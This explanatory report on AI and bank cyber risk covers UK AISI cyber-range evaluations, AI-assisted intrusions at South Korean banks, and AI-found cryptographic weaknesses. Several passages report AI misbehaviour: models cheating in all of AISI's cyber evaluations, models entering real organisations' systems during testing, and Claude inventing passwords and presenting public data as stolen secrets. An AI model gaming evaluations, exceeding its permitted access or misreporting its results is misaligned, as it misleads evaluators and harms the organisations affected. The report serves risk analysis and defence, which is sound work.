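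GPT-5.5 also took over the network in three of ten attempts. In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in six. Ten attempts are too few to compare the models precisely, since a model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The rise in the average number of steps is better evidence of progress.

By midsummer, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint British and American assessment. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed it once in ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview first did. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, and its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting the attack.

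The scores also depend on how much computing the tester pays for. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker with a larger budget could probably get further without knowing any more about security. In July AISI also reported that models had cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations, so some scores may have been inflated by shortcuts that would not exist in a real network.

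### A simulated industrial plant

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, includes an industrial control system, the kind of computer system that operates pumps, valves and switches. Operators of real plants try to keep such systems separate from their office networks. According to *BlueSTAR* (2026), industrial security standards recommend a layout in which the control network is physically separate and an attacker can reach it only through an intermediate engineering network.

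Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower in April because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure was not evidence that industrial equipment is hard for AI to attack. In May, the newer version became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

The result suggests that separating a power or water company's office network from its plant may not stop a capable model if nobody is watching the network. It does not show that a model could cut off a city's electricity or water. Cooling Tower is one simulated site with no defenders. Real plants differ in their equipment, and many have mechanical safety devices and staff who can take manual control. A wide blackout would also require disrupting many sites at once, or a few that are essential to the rest of the grid. AISI did not test any of this. Whether a model could cause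 such outages still matters to banks, because their data centres need electricity and cooling.

### The price of a run

In July Aldasoro and colleagues estimated the cost of a complete AI-run attack by multiplying the length of a full run, about 100 million tokens, by the prices that cloud companies charge for each model. They estimated that a run with Mythos Preview would cost between $5,000 and $10,000. The range is wide because companies charge more for tokens that a model writes than for those it reads, and the mix varies. A run with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 would cost roughly a fifth as much, and one with DeepSeek or Grok could cost only $50 to $100.

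AISI put the cost of runs of that length far lower, at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. This is probably because an agent rereads its earlier work before each new action, and companies usually charge much less for text that the model has recently processed. If Opus 4.8 costs about the same to run as Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview costs five times as much, a Mythos Preview run would cost around $425. The estimates by Aldasoro and colleagues are therefore probably much too high.

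Both sets of figures are costs per attempt. At three successes in ten attempts, each success with Mythos Preview would cost between $17,000 and $33,000 on the higher estimates and about $1,400 on the lower one. The smart-contract comparison assumed $5,000 for a few days of a human specialist's work, which falls between these estimates, so in April it was unclear whether AI was the cheaper way to attack a network like The Last Ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro's figure was only $1.19, but the model got less far than Sonnet 4.5 and never completed the range.

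### Zero Energy

AISI needed a harder test once several models could complete The Last Ones. It spent five months building one, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its defences. The simulated company has separately administered office, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators, and software that looks for malicious activity on each computer. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route to the target. The model had to obtain a credential for the research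 network's main administrator account without any hints.

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median time and cost.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
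| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs don't rule out occasional failures, since a model with a true success rate of 80% would succeed in all twelve about 7% of the time. But the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded, is much too large to be luck.

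The models also formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on earlier ranges, perhaps because a model could complete those ranges by finding weaknesses planted in them.

The results are relevant to Critical, OpenAI's highest category of cyber risk. A model can reach this category by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI had already said it could not rule out that the model reached this level.

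### What the simulations leave out

Both models started with more access than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, the researchers said the models had in effect started "from a position of assumed compromise". AISI plans to test the next version from both outside and inside the network.

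The error matters less for a bank that assumes somebody will eventually get in, perhaps by deceiving an employee or compromising a supplier. But it means that the $168 leaves out the cost of getting in. If getting into a network cost $2,000 per attempt and worked one time in ten, each successful entry would cost $20,000 on average, and the model's work inside would add less than 1%. The cost of getting in would then matter far more than the cost of the model in the break-even rule for attacks.

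The absence of human defenders is more important. The Last Ones had neither defenders nor defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team investigated alerts or disconnected machines. If each step of a 32-step attack had a 5% chance of alerting someone who would shut the attacker out, a model that performed every step perfectly would still complete the attack only 19% of the time.

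Other research suggests that stealth is a real weakness. The security company Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports separate tests of the two generations of OpenAI models. Average success on small tests of finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, while success at evading detection barely changed, from 51% to 52%. GPT-6 Astra also could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. That seems to conflict with the Zero Energy results, but the two organisations used different targets, and AISI had switched off one of Windows' stronger protections because it did not work well in the simulation.

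Attacks on undefended networks are weak evidence about defended ones. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an AI attacker took over both networks it faced when nobody opposed it. One had weaknesses such as factory-set passwords and passwords reused across services, which are common in real organisations but take little ingenuity to exploit.

Speed may partly make up for the lack of stealth. An attack that started at 6 p.m. and took GPT-6.2 Astra's median time would finish at 9.24 the next morning, and one as fast as its best run would finish before midnight. A bank whose security staff work only office hours could lose control of its network before anyone read the first alert. The thieves at Bangladesh Bank chose a Thursday evening because nobody would be watching over the weekend.

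Real networks also differ from Zero Energy in ways that could help attackers or defenders. They are larger, usually rely on cloud services and have users whose ordinary activity makes an intruder harder to notice. They also contain old systems and forgotten accounts, while AISI's network was tidy. Its software dated from before September 2026 and so lacked the latest security fixes, but many companies are further behind. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

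Haigh's judgement seems about right. He warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He advised organisations to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

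### Skill as a protection

Banks have assumed that there are few capable attackers. Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, wrote to business leaders in April 2026 that the most serious attacks had for years relied on "a small number of highly skilled criminals", and that this was changing (Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*). AISI's results support her claim for the part of an attack that happens inside a network. Someone who can get in, and has a strong model with its safeguards off, no longer needs to know how to carry out the rest of the attack.

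For now, the second condition excludes many people. AISI tested the Astra models without the safeguards that public users face, and OpenAI can monitor customers and close their accounts. Nobody can do that with a model people download and run on their own machines. In July AISI found that leading downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. That comparison did not show whether downloadable models could match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the gap might widen again. Haigh expects downloadable models comparable to Astra during 2027.

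A bank can therefore no longer rely on most intruders who control one machine lacking the skill to go further. It should plan for an intruder to spread from one computer across the network overnight, and have someone on duty at all hours with the authority to disconnect machines. Attackers still need a way in, and thieves need a way to get the money out. Both depend on more than technical skill, and AISI's ranges did not test them.

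## The intrusions at South Korean banks in autumn 2026: AI tools in a real attack

In late September and early October 2026, somebody using AI tools broke into South Korean financial firms and copied personal data on tens of thousands of people. At least nine banks were targets, according to *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026), a Reuters story in The Business Times. The attacker broke in from outside, whereas in the UK AI Security Institute's tests a model attacked a simulated company and started with a connection to its network. The intrusions test the assumption that capable attackers are few and that attacks cost more than most targets yield.

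### What the attacker took

The first intrusions came to light on 30 September. On 6 October the South Korean police opened a formal investigation with 28 officers and named seven firms that had lost data, as NewsTomato's *경찰, 금융기관 해킹 정식 수사 전환…4개팀 28명 투입* (2026) reports. Four of the firms said how many people the theft affected.

| Institution | People affected |
|---|---|
| Yegaram Savings Bank | about 40,000 |
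| Shinhan Bank | about 25,000 |
| KB Kookmin Bank | 119 |
| Hana Bank | 89 |

The other three were BNK Busan Bank, Welcome Savings Bank and Hyundai Capital. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) reports that Woori Bank and NH NongHyup Bank found signs of attempts but no leak. The four figures add up to about 65,200. The FBI later put the campaign's total at about 67,000 people, according to *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

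At one bank the attacker got into a service that loan brokers use to check the progress of applications, and at another into a mobile work system for employees. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) gives the fullest account. Shinhan customers had their names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits stolen, which would help a scammer offer them a fake loan convincingly by phone.

South Korea's Financial Services Commission, the main financial regulator, has since published much larger totals. It counted 16 firms and about 100,000 records on 14 October, then 37 firms and about 473,000 records by 3 November. These totals are a poor measure of this one campaign because, in mid-October, the commission was still investigating whether the incidents were connected and whether AI had played a part in them.

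### The files on the attacker's servers

The best evidence comes from CrowdStrike, the security company whose faulty update caused the 2024 outage. *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), which the company published on 7 October, linked the attacks to a single internet address. The attacker had left folders publicly accessible on the server at that address and on another in Hong Kong. The folders contained settings for an AI tool called ARTEX and records of the attacker's sessions with Claude Code.

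ARTEX is an open-source agent for penetration testing, in which a firm has someone attack its own systems to find weak points. A Chinese security engineer published it in 2026, and in September it won a Chinese contest for AI agents that attack and defend networks, according to iNews24's *韓 금융사 해킹 악용 정황 'ARTEX'는 中 AI 보안도구* (2026). It has no AI model of its own. It divides an operator's instructions into tasks for several agents, which run on whatever outside model the operator connects.

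The attacker mainly used DeepSeek v4.1-flash, a Chinese model. The attacker also used Claude Code, Anthropic's program for letting a model work on a computer, but at least some of those sessions ran on other companies' models, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. The published evidence therefore does not fully support headlines that blamed Claude for the hacking.

CrowdStrike was more cautious about some of its conclusions than about others.

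| Question | CrowdStrike's answer |
|---|---|
| Did the attacker use ARTEX? | Yes |
| Does the attacker speak Chinese? | Likely, with moderate confidence |
| Did the attacker want money? | Likely, with moderate confidence |
| Do the personal details in the files belong to the attacker? | Likely, but they cannot definitively identify anyone |
| How many organisations did the attacker breach? | Unconfirmed |

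The company based its moderate confidence on the Chinese tool and on prompts written in Chinese. These are reasonable evidence of the attacker's language but weak evidence of motive. The attacker also asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data and which Telegram groups deal in it, which suggests a financial motive. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), relaying a report by BleepingComputer, adds that the records showed no specific plan for making money. Both findings would fit an attacker who stole the data first and looked for a buyer afterwards.

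The personal details come from a session in which the user asked for a security researcher's CV that included results from the hacking. They describe a 26-year-old in the southern province of Guangdong, but the user had first entered a birth date that would make the person 19, according to The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026). A man who answered the phone number in the files told Reuters he knew nothing about the matter. The single CV and single set of servers are consistent with one attacker, though in October the police were also considering an organised group.

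By 8 October the police had traced 28 internet addresses, most of which the attacker had used as cover. On 20 October they added a suspected offence under the law on electronic financial transactions, Newspim (2026) reported. Three days later a new agency for serious crimes left the case with the police, because they had already made substantial progress and were working with foreign agencies. They were still trying to trace the suspect at that point, according to Seoul Shinmun (2026).

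### Copied records and altered records

Hwang Suk-jin, a professor at Dongguk University, told Lee that the damage was limited because the attacker had reached the banks' supporting networks, which have weaker security, but not their core systems. The regulator's findings fit this account. iNews24's *37개 금융사 정보유출 47.3만건⋯금융권 580곳 보안 전수점검* (2026) reports that by early November the regulator had found leaked account numbers but no leaked account passwords. Thieves had taken about 1 billion won (roughly $750,000), but from accounts in which small cryptocurrency exchanges, electronic payment firms and online lenders pooled their customers' funds. No individual customer was yet known to have lost money.

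Whether an intruder copies a bank's records or changes them matters a great deal for financial stability. Suppose an intruder copies the details of 25,000 of a bank's million customers. If the bank pays each affected customer €100 in compensation, it pays €2.5 million in total. Every balance is still correct, and payments continue.

If the intruder changed 25,000 of the bank's one million balances and the bank couldn't tell which, it would have to compare every balance with a clean copy before relying on any of them, even though 97.5% would be correct. In the meantime, it might have to stop making payments, which could leave other banks short of cash.

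False payment orders fall between these cases. On 3 November somebody used a flaw in a foreign supplier's system to send 427 forged transfers from the accounts of 418 customers of Taiwan's Bank SinoPac, taking about NT$41.8 million. The Taiwanese news site udn (2026) reported that the bank repaid its customers the same day and that the receiving account was frozen, and did not mention AI. The theft was a nuisance to the bank but did not threaten the financial system, because the sum was small and the bank could identify every false transfer.

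Whoever attacked the Korean banks may not have tried to reach their core systems, so the outcome is weak evidence that those systems would have withstood an attack. Hwang thought the intrusions might have been a first test of the banks' weaknesses. The stolen data could also help with a second attempt, since it included the names and contact details of outside developers who work for the banks. An attacker could email those developers, much as the thieves who robbed Bangladesh Bank began by emailing its staff.

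South Korea's rules separating banks' internal networks from the internet may have helped contain the damage. But the regulator is considering relaxing the rules because they also make it harder for banks to use outside AI services to find flaws in their own systems.

### Espionage with AI agents

Anthropic had disclosed a more ambitious campaign in November 2025. It reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as stolen secrets, so the operators had to check its results.

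Critics such as the security researcher Kevin Beaumont replied that the attackers had done nothing new, because they had mostly used familiar tools and attackers have automated their work for decades. Critics also complained that Anthropic had published no technical details that other defenders could use to look for the same intruders.

Both objections are fair, and the 80% to 90% figure is hard to interpret. If an agent runs 900 of the 1,000 commands in an attack, it has done 90% of the work by that count, even if a person made every difficult choice. But an agent can read an error message and try something else, whereas an ordinary script stops when it meets something its author did not foresee. An attack that needs less skilled labour than before weakens the banks' assumption, even if the attack is not new.

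A campaign in October 2026 was much larger. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a group linked to China that used ARTEX, also mainly with a DeepSeek model. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in eleven days. According to CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers, a person can type up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX sometimes issued more than 1,500. The company told reporters that about 140 targets were compromised, including some where it had only moderate confidence that the intrusion had succeeded. For only nine targets did its report confirm what the intruders did after getting in.

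Anthropic, Google and Meta also confirmed in 2026 that AI models had entered the systems of real organisations during testing. Nobody had meant to attack those organisations, so an intrusion can now happen without anyone intending it.

### Why the evidence is thin

Attackers do not report which tools they use. Anthropic could see the 2025 campaign because the group was using its service. The Korean case became public in such detail because the attacker left folders open. According to *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign*, reposted on thenote.app, researchers at the security firm Hunt.io came across another AI-assisted campaign in June 2026 while tracking servers already known to be malicious.

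Victims, too, often can't tell whether an attack used AI. In *駭客猛攻金融業 國銀今年探測攻擊逾2000萬次、AI上陣協防*, udn asked three Taiwanese banks whether AI had attacked them. Two had found no attack they could clearly attribute to AI acting on its own. The third said attacks were now so automated that it was hard in practice to tell whether AI was involved.

The known cases are also unrepresentative, because careless attackers are easier to identify. Suppose 100 attackers use AI, 20 of them careless and 80 careful. If investigators identify half of the careless attackers and one in 40 of the careful ones, they will know of ten careless attackers and two careful ones. Careless attackers would then make up five-sixths of the known cases but only a fifth of the total. The Korean attacker's apparent lack of skill is therefore weak evidence about who else is using these tools.

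Internet addresses are poor evidence of who is behind an attack. In October, South Korean authorities detected about 4.4 million attempts to probe financial systems from North Korean addresses, none of which led to a confirmed breach. The country's financial supervisor had already warned that attackers may route their traffic through other places, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korean IP addresses linked to 4.4 million attempts*. Lim Jong-in, a professor at Korea University, made a similar point about ARTEX, a Chinese tool that people anywhere can download.

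CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks, counted about 45 attacks by adversaries using AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October, before the month had ended. Part of the increase is probably real, but investigators also learned in October what traces ARTEX leaves, so they would have found more cases even if attacks had not increased. The agents' own claims are even less reliable than these counts. Amazon recorded ARTEX agents attacking its decoy systems but could not verify what they reported achieving elsewhere.

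### Less skill and cheaper attempts

Meyers thought the Korean attacker had fairly limited technical skill and probably could not have run the campaign without AI, according to Punto Informatico's *Hacker usa l'AI per attaccare le banche, ma Claude lo tradisce*. Lim estimated that human hackers would have needed weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on that scale. Both are expert judgements, and the files do not show how much of the work the agents did on their own.

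The firms' defences are another possible explanation. After the intrusions, the regulator asked 555 financial firms to check themselves against a list of 12 urgent items, and 130 reported gaps, according to Newspim's *금융당국 "16곳 해킹·정보 10만건 유출…130곳 보안관리 미흡"* (2026). The gaps included missing patches, systems their makers no longer support, no round-the-clock monitoring, and outward-facing systems that failed to check who was using them. A person with ordinary tools might have exploited some of these. An agent's main advantage may have been the ability to search many firms for them in a few days.

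A separate Korean case also suggests that AI mostly increased the scale of attacks. In October the police announced that they had arrested seven people over intrusions at some 90 organisations, including hospitals, golf courses and private academies. The alleged ringleader had taught himself to hack and had once worked in penetration testing. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations* reports that the intrusions began in September 2025, almost a year before he started using generative AI extensively, and that the operation grew significantly after he did. The group demanded about $272,000 from 38 victims, an average of some $7,200 each. Paying a specialist $5,000 per victim for a few days' work would have used up most of that, even if every victim had paid.

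The AI itself can cost very little. In one intrusion of the October espionage campaign, the agents that planned the work read about 1.4 billion tokens. At the $1.19 per 100 million tokens that AISI reported for DeepSeek V4 Pro, those tokens would cost about $17. Some attackers pay nothing. The agents that Amazon observed looked for other people's credentials for commercial AI models and used the stolen ones to pay for further searches.

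Withdrawing a tool does little to reverse this. ARTEX's original page disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but copies and a commercial edition kept circulating. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, some of which may have belonged to legitimate testers. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) reports that a financially motivated group it calls Storm-3358 began using ARTEX against financial firms in October.

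The Korean intrusions go beyond AISI's simulations by showing that AI tools can also help an attacker break in from outside, at large banks in normal operation. The attacker apparently needed neither a specialist's skill nor the most capable closed models. Banks should therefore no longer rely on a shortage of capable attackers to protect their broker portals, staff apps and other outlying systems. For core ledgers and payment systems, the evidence that AI can replace a skilled attacker still comes mainly from simulations. The Korean attacker took data but had apparently not yet found a buyer, so the case does not show that such attacks are profitable.

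## The cryptographic weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the methods, and American and British officials see no immediate threat to the public. Almost every bank relies on the same few cryptographic methods, so a break in the mathematics could do far more damage than the attacks described so far, none of which required breaking any cryptography. The thieves at Bangladesh Bank sent their orders through the bank's own SWIFT connection, and the Korean attacker got in through poorly guarded outlying systems.

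### What cryptography does for a bank

Cryptography keeps messages secret, shows who sent them and reveals whether anyone has changed them. When a customer pays by card, the chip uses a secret key to compute a short code from the amount and other details of the payment. Her bank holds the same key and repeats the calculation. If the codes match, the genuine card took part and nobody has altered the amount.

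When a customer logs in to her bank, her browser checks a certificate, a signed statement that a particular key belongs to the bank. The browser and the bank's server then agree on a new secret key to encrypt the session. If a thief could forge the certificate, the customer might type her password into a copy of the bank's website.

Software updates also carry signatures, and a machine should reject any update whose signature fails the check. An attacker who could forge a signature could get the machine to install his program as an official update, without having to find a flaw in the machine. The makers of Flame, a spying program discovered in 2012, did this to Windows by exploiting MD5, an old method that researchers had shown in 2004 to be weak.

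Unlike the card and the bank, a browser and a website usually do not share a key in advance, so they need public-key cryptography, in which each owner publishes one key and keeps a matching one private. RSA is the best-known method. A toy version shows how a bank could sign the number 4.

1. The bank multiplies two prime numbers, 3 and 11. It publishes the product, 33, and a checking number, 3, and keeps a signing number, 7, secret.
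2. To sign, it calculates 4^7 = 16,384 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature.
3. Anyone can check the signature by calculating 16^3 = 4,096 and dividing by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the message. If somebody had changed the message to 5, the check would fail.

A forger needs the secret number, 7, and can work it out by splitting 33 into 3 and 11. Subtracting 1 from each and multiplying the results gives 2 × 10 = 20, and 7 is the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20. Splitting 33 is easy, but RSA-2048, which is widely used in banking, uses a product of 617 digits. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other common public-key method, relies on a different calculation that is also easy to do but hard to reverse.

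A recent record gives a rough measure of RSA-2048's safety margin. In September an Anthropic engineer used Claude to help break an 896-bit RSA challenge, which took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. By the usual formula for the best published method, factoring a 2,048-bit number takes roughly 30 billion times as much work, or about 800 million years on the same chips. A shortcut that made factoring a million times faster would be a major discovery, but breaking RSA-2048 would still take about 800 years. If the shortcut made it a billion times faster, that would drop to about ten months.

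### A weak method and a faulty program

PayRead's missing length check was a mistake in one program, and its maintainers could correct it. A weakness in RSA itself would be present in every program that used RSA, even those with no programming errors. Patching one product would not fix it, nor would buying from different suppliers if they all used RSA, so users would have to switch to another method.

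Anthropic reported a weakness of this kind in July, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK, a proposed signature method that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was evaluating, and HAWK's designers withdrew it. Wetmore (2026) argued that this was good news because the evaluation had worked, in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, published by the security company Entrust. That is fair for a candidate that no real system used, but RSA and elliptic curves are in use almost everywhere, so nobody can simply withdraw them.

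Mythos Preview also found a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used method for encrypting data with a shared key. The attack does not work on the full version.

### The lattice papers of 30 November

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could efficiently break RSA, and the same approach works against elliptic-curve cryptography. No such machine is known to exist, but NIST has spent a decade choosing replacements. It published the main ones in 2024, including ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures. These methods are called post-quantum cryptography because they are meant to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers.

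The ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points. A typical problem is to find the grid point closest to a given position. This is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows a fast way to do it in hundreds. Both standards use structured lattices, whose repeating pattern makes keys shorter and calculations faster but might also give an attacker something to exploit.

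On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results from unreleased Claude models. One describes a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems faster than any earlier method, but only when the problems are very large. A hypothetical example shows how a method can be faster in theory but useless in practice. Suppose the old method takes 2^n steps for a problem of size n, and the new one takes n^100. At size 2,048 the new method is much faster, taking 2^1,100 steps instead of 2^2,048. But at size 128 it takes 2^700 steps, compared with 2^128 for the old method.

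The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, had seen the work in advance. Vadim Lyubashevsky, an IBM cryptographer and member of the group, said in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that even 2^1,000 quantum operations would fall well short of breaking the weakest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The new algorithm gains its advantage as the individual building blocks of a lattice grow. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the block size fixed and become stronger by using more blocks, according to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*.

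The group still expects somebody to improve the attack soon. Anthropic said it was now "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of the two standards over the long run, and more confident in unstructured lattices. No bank needs to change anything today because of the papers, which the head of one cryptocurrency company called a "complete nothingburger", according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). But a bank buying equipment that must last until 2045 has a new reason to make sure it can replace the cryptography later.

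### The weaknesses in cryptography now in use

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the country's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The same day, the NSA and two other American agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Many readers connected the disclosure with the lattice papers, but the companies said the two were separate in a joint statement published by OpenAI on 5 December.

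| | Lattice papers | Weaknesses announced on 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What they concern | Structured lattices | Some cryptography now in use |
| Effect on ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Theoretical, at sizes nobody uses | None |
| Quantum computer needed | Yes, an impossibly large one | Not disclosed |
| Details | Published | Withheld |

The companies named no affected methods and withheld their techniques and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were in the mathematics and had always existed. They had told the American government promptly and had since restricted access to the findings.

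Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), provided some confirmation, saying there had been a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. He added that people should not worry about the security of their bank accounts.

Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor quoted by The Block on 2 December, suggested that the NSA was acting urgently either because someone had found a faster way for ordinary computers to attack the problems behind RSA or elliptic curves, or because the agency was worried about lattices. The companies have since said that the weaknesses have nothing to do with the lattice papers, which makes the second explanation much less likely but does not confirm the first. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had been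 briefed on the findings. Gongora's *Digital security* quotes his reply when asked what they affected: "Assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography".

In the last weekend of November, a rumour spread, with help from Elon Musk, that an American AI company had cracked RSA-2048. Nothing published since has supported it, and the Financial Times reported that the December findings do not break RSA-2048. That report and Prince's advice can both be right, because even a method a million times faster would not make it feasible to break RSA-2048.

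Bitcoin's price fell sharply on the news. Its owners authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures, so a report about RSA did little to reassure them. However, the fall is weak evidence about the mathematics, because most traders had no special knowledge of it.

Outsiders cannot check the claim themselves. When Google withheld an improved quantum attack on elliptic curves earlier in 2026, it published a zero-knowledge proof, which showed that the algorithm existed without revealing it, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI included no such proof in their statement. But British confirmation and the American government's response make it very likely that the weaknesses are real, though their size is unknown.

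The findings may not stay secret for long. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, although they have not said whether the weaknesses were the same. Other laboratories, including some that would not tell the public, could presumably find them too.

### Why replacement takes years

A bank first has to find everywhere it uses cryptography. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that many applications and devices come with their own copies of cryptographic software, which the bank must update separately. The search resembles the hunt for Log4j, except that nearly every program that communicates over a network is affected. In LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*, Whitehouse compared the complexity to that of the millennium bug.

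Manufacturers often build a key into a device so that it will start only with software they have signed. On some devices, nobody can replace that key or the method it uses, so the owner has to replace the device. The new methods also produce larger signatures, which is a problem for devices with little memory. A signature from the smallest version of ML-DSA takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature.

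Banks also depend on their partners. Suppose a bank exchanges data with 400 other organisations, and each has a 98% chance of being ready by 2031. On average, eight will not be ready, and the chance that all 400 will be ready is about 0.03%. The bank must then either cut off the late partners or keep the old method running for them. If it keeps the old method, an attacker may be able to force other connections to use it too, in what is called a downgrade attack.

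Earlier transitions to new cryptographic standards took decades. In 2005, researchers published a theoretical attack on SHA-1, which digital signatures relied on to make short fingerprints of files. Others carried out a practical attack in 2017, and NIST has given federal agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using SHA-1. In 1998, a purpose-built machine cracked DES, an American encryption standard from the 1970s, in less than three days. NIST allowed agencies to encrypt new data with a strengthened form, Triple DES, until the end of 2023. The twelve years between the theoretical and practical attacks on SHA-1 are a poor guide to the next case if AI does much of the work of turning theory into a practical attack.

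The current transition to post-quantum cryptography is further along in keeping data secret than in proving identity. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, according to Whitehouse. Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears* reports that the share at Cloudflare is 73% for connections from people's browsers, but that only 18% of the servers behind the websites support the new methods. Cloudflare's figures concern the secrecy of the data, and certificates on most of those connections still use the older signatures, so someone who could forge them could impersonate a bank. Cloudflare has brought forward its plan for new certificates from about 2029 to 2027.

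### The deadlines

The American dates come from Vought (2026), *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a June memorandum to federal agencies. British banks can follow the NCSC's timetable, which is advice for large organisations in general.

| Step | US federal agencies | NCSC timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Migration plan | October 2026 | 2028 |
| Secret keys in the most important systems | End of 2030 | Start of 2031 |
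| Signatures in the most important systems | End of 2031 | Start of 2031 |
| Remaining systems | 2035 | 2035 |

Under a separate American timetable, new purchases for national security systems must use post-quantum methods from 1 January 2027. The agencies' joint statement of 2 December listed finance among the critical sectors but gave banks no dates or technical requirements, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

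Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own migrations forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. They know what they found, so their hurry is some evidence that 2031 is late. But they are young companies with modern software and valuable secrets, and could probably migrate faster than an old bank regardless of what they had found.

### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for whether an organisation has enough time. It is in trouble if

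X + Y > Z

where X is the number of years its data must stay secret, Y is the number of years it needs to migrate, and Z is the number of years until someone can break the old method. X matters because an attacker can record scrambled data now and read it later. The NSA says that adversaries are already doing this, CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports.

Suppose a bank starts migrating at the end of 2026 and needs five years to finish. The table applies the test to data the bank sends just before it finishes. The figures for how long each kind of data must stay secret are invented.

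| Data | X | X + Y | Safe if the break comes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time login code | 0 years | 5 years | 2031 |
| Card number | 4 years | 9 years | 2035 |
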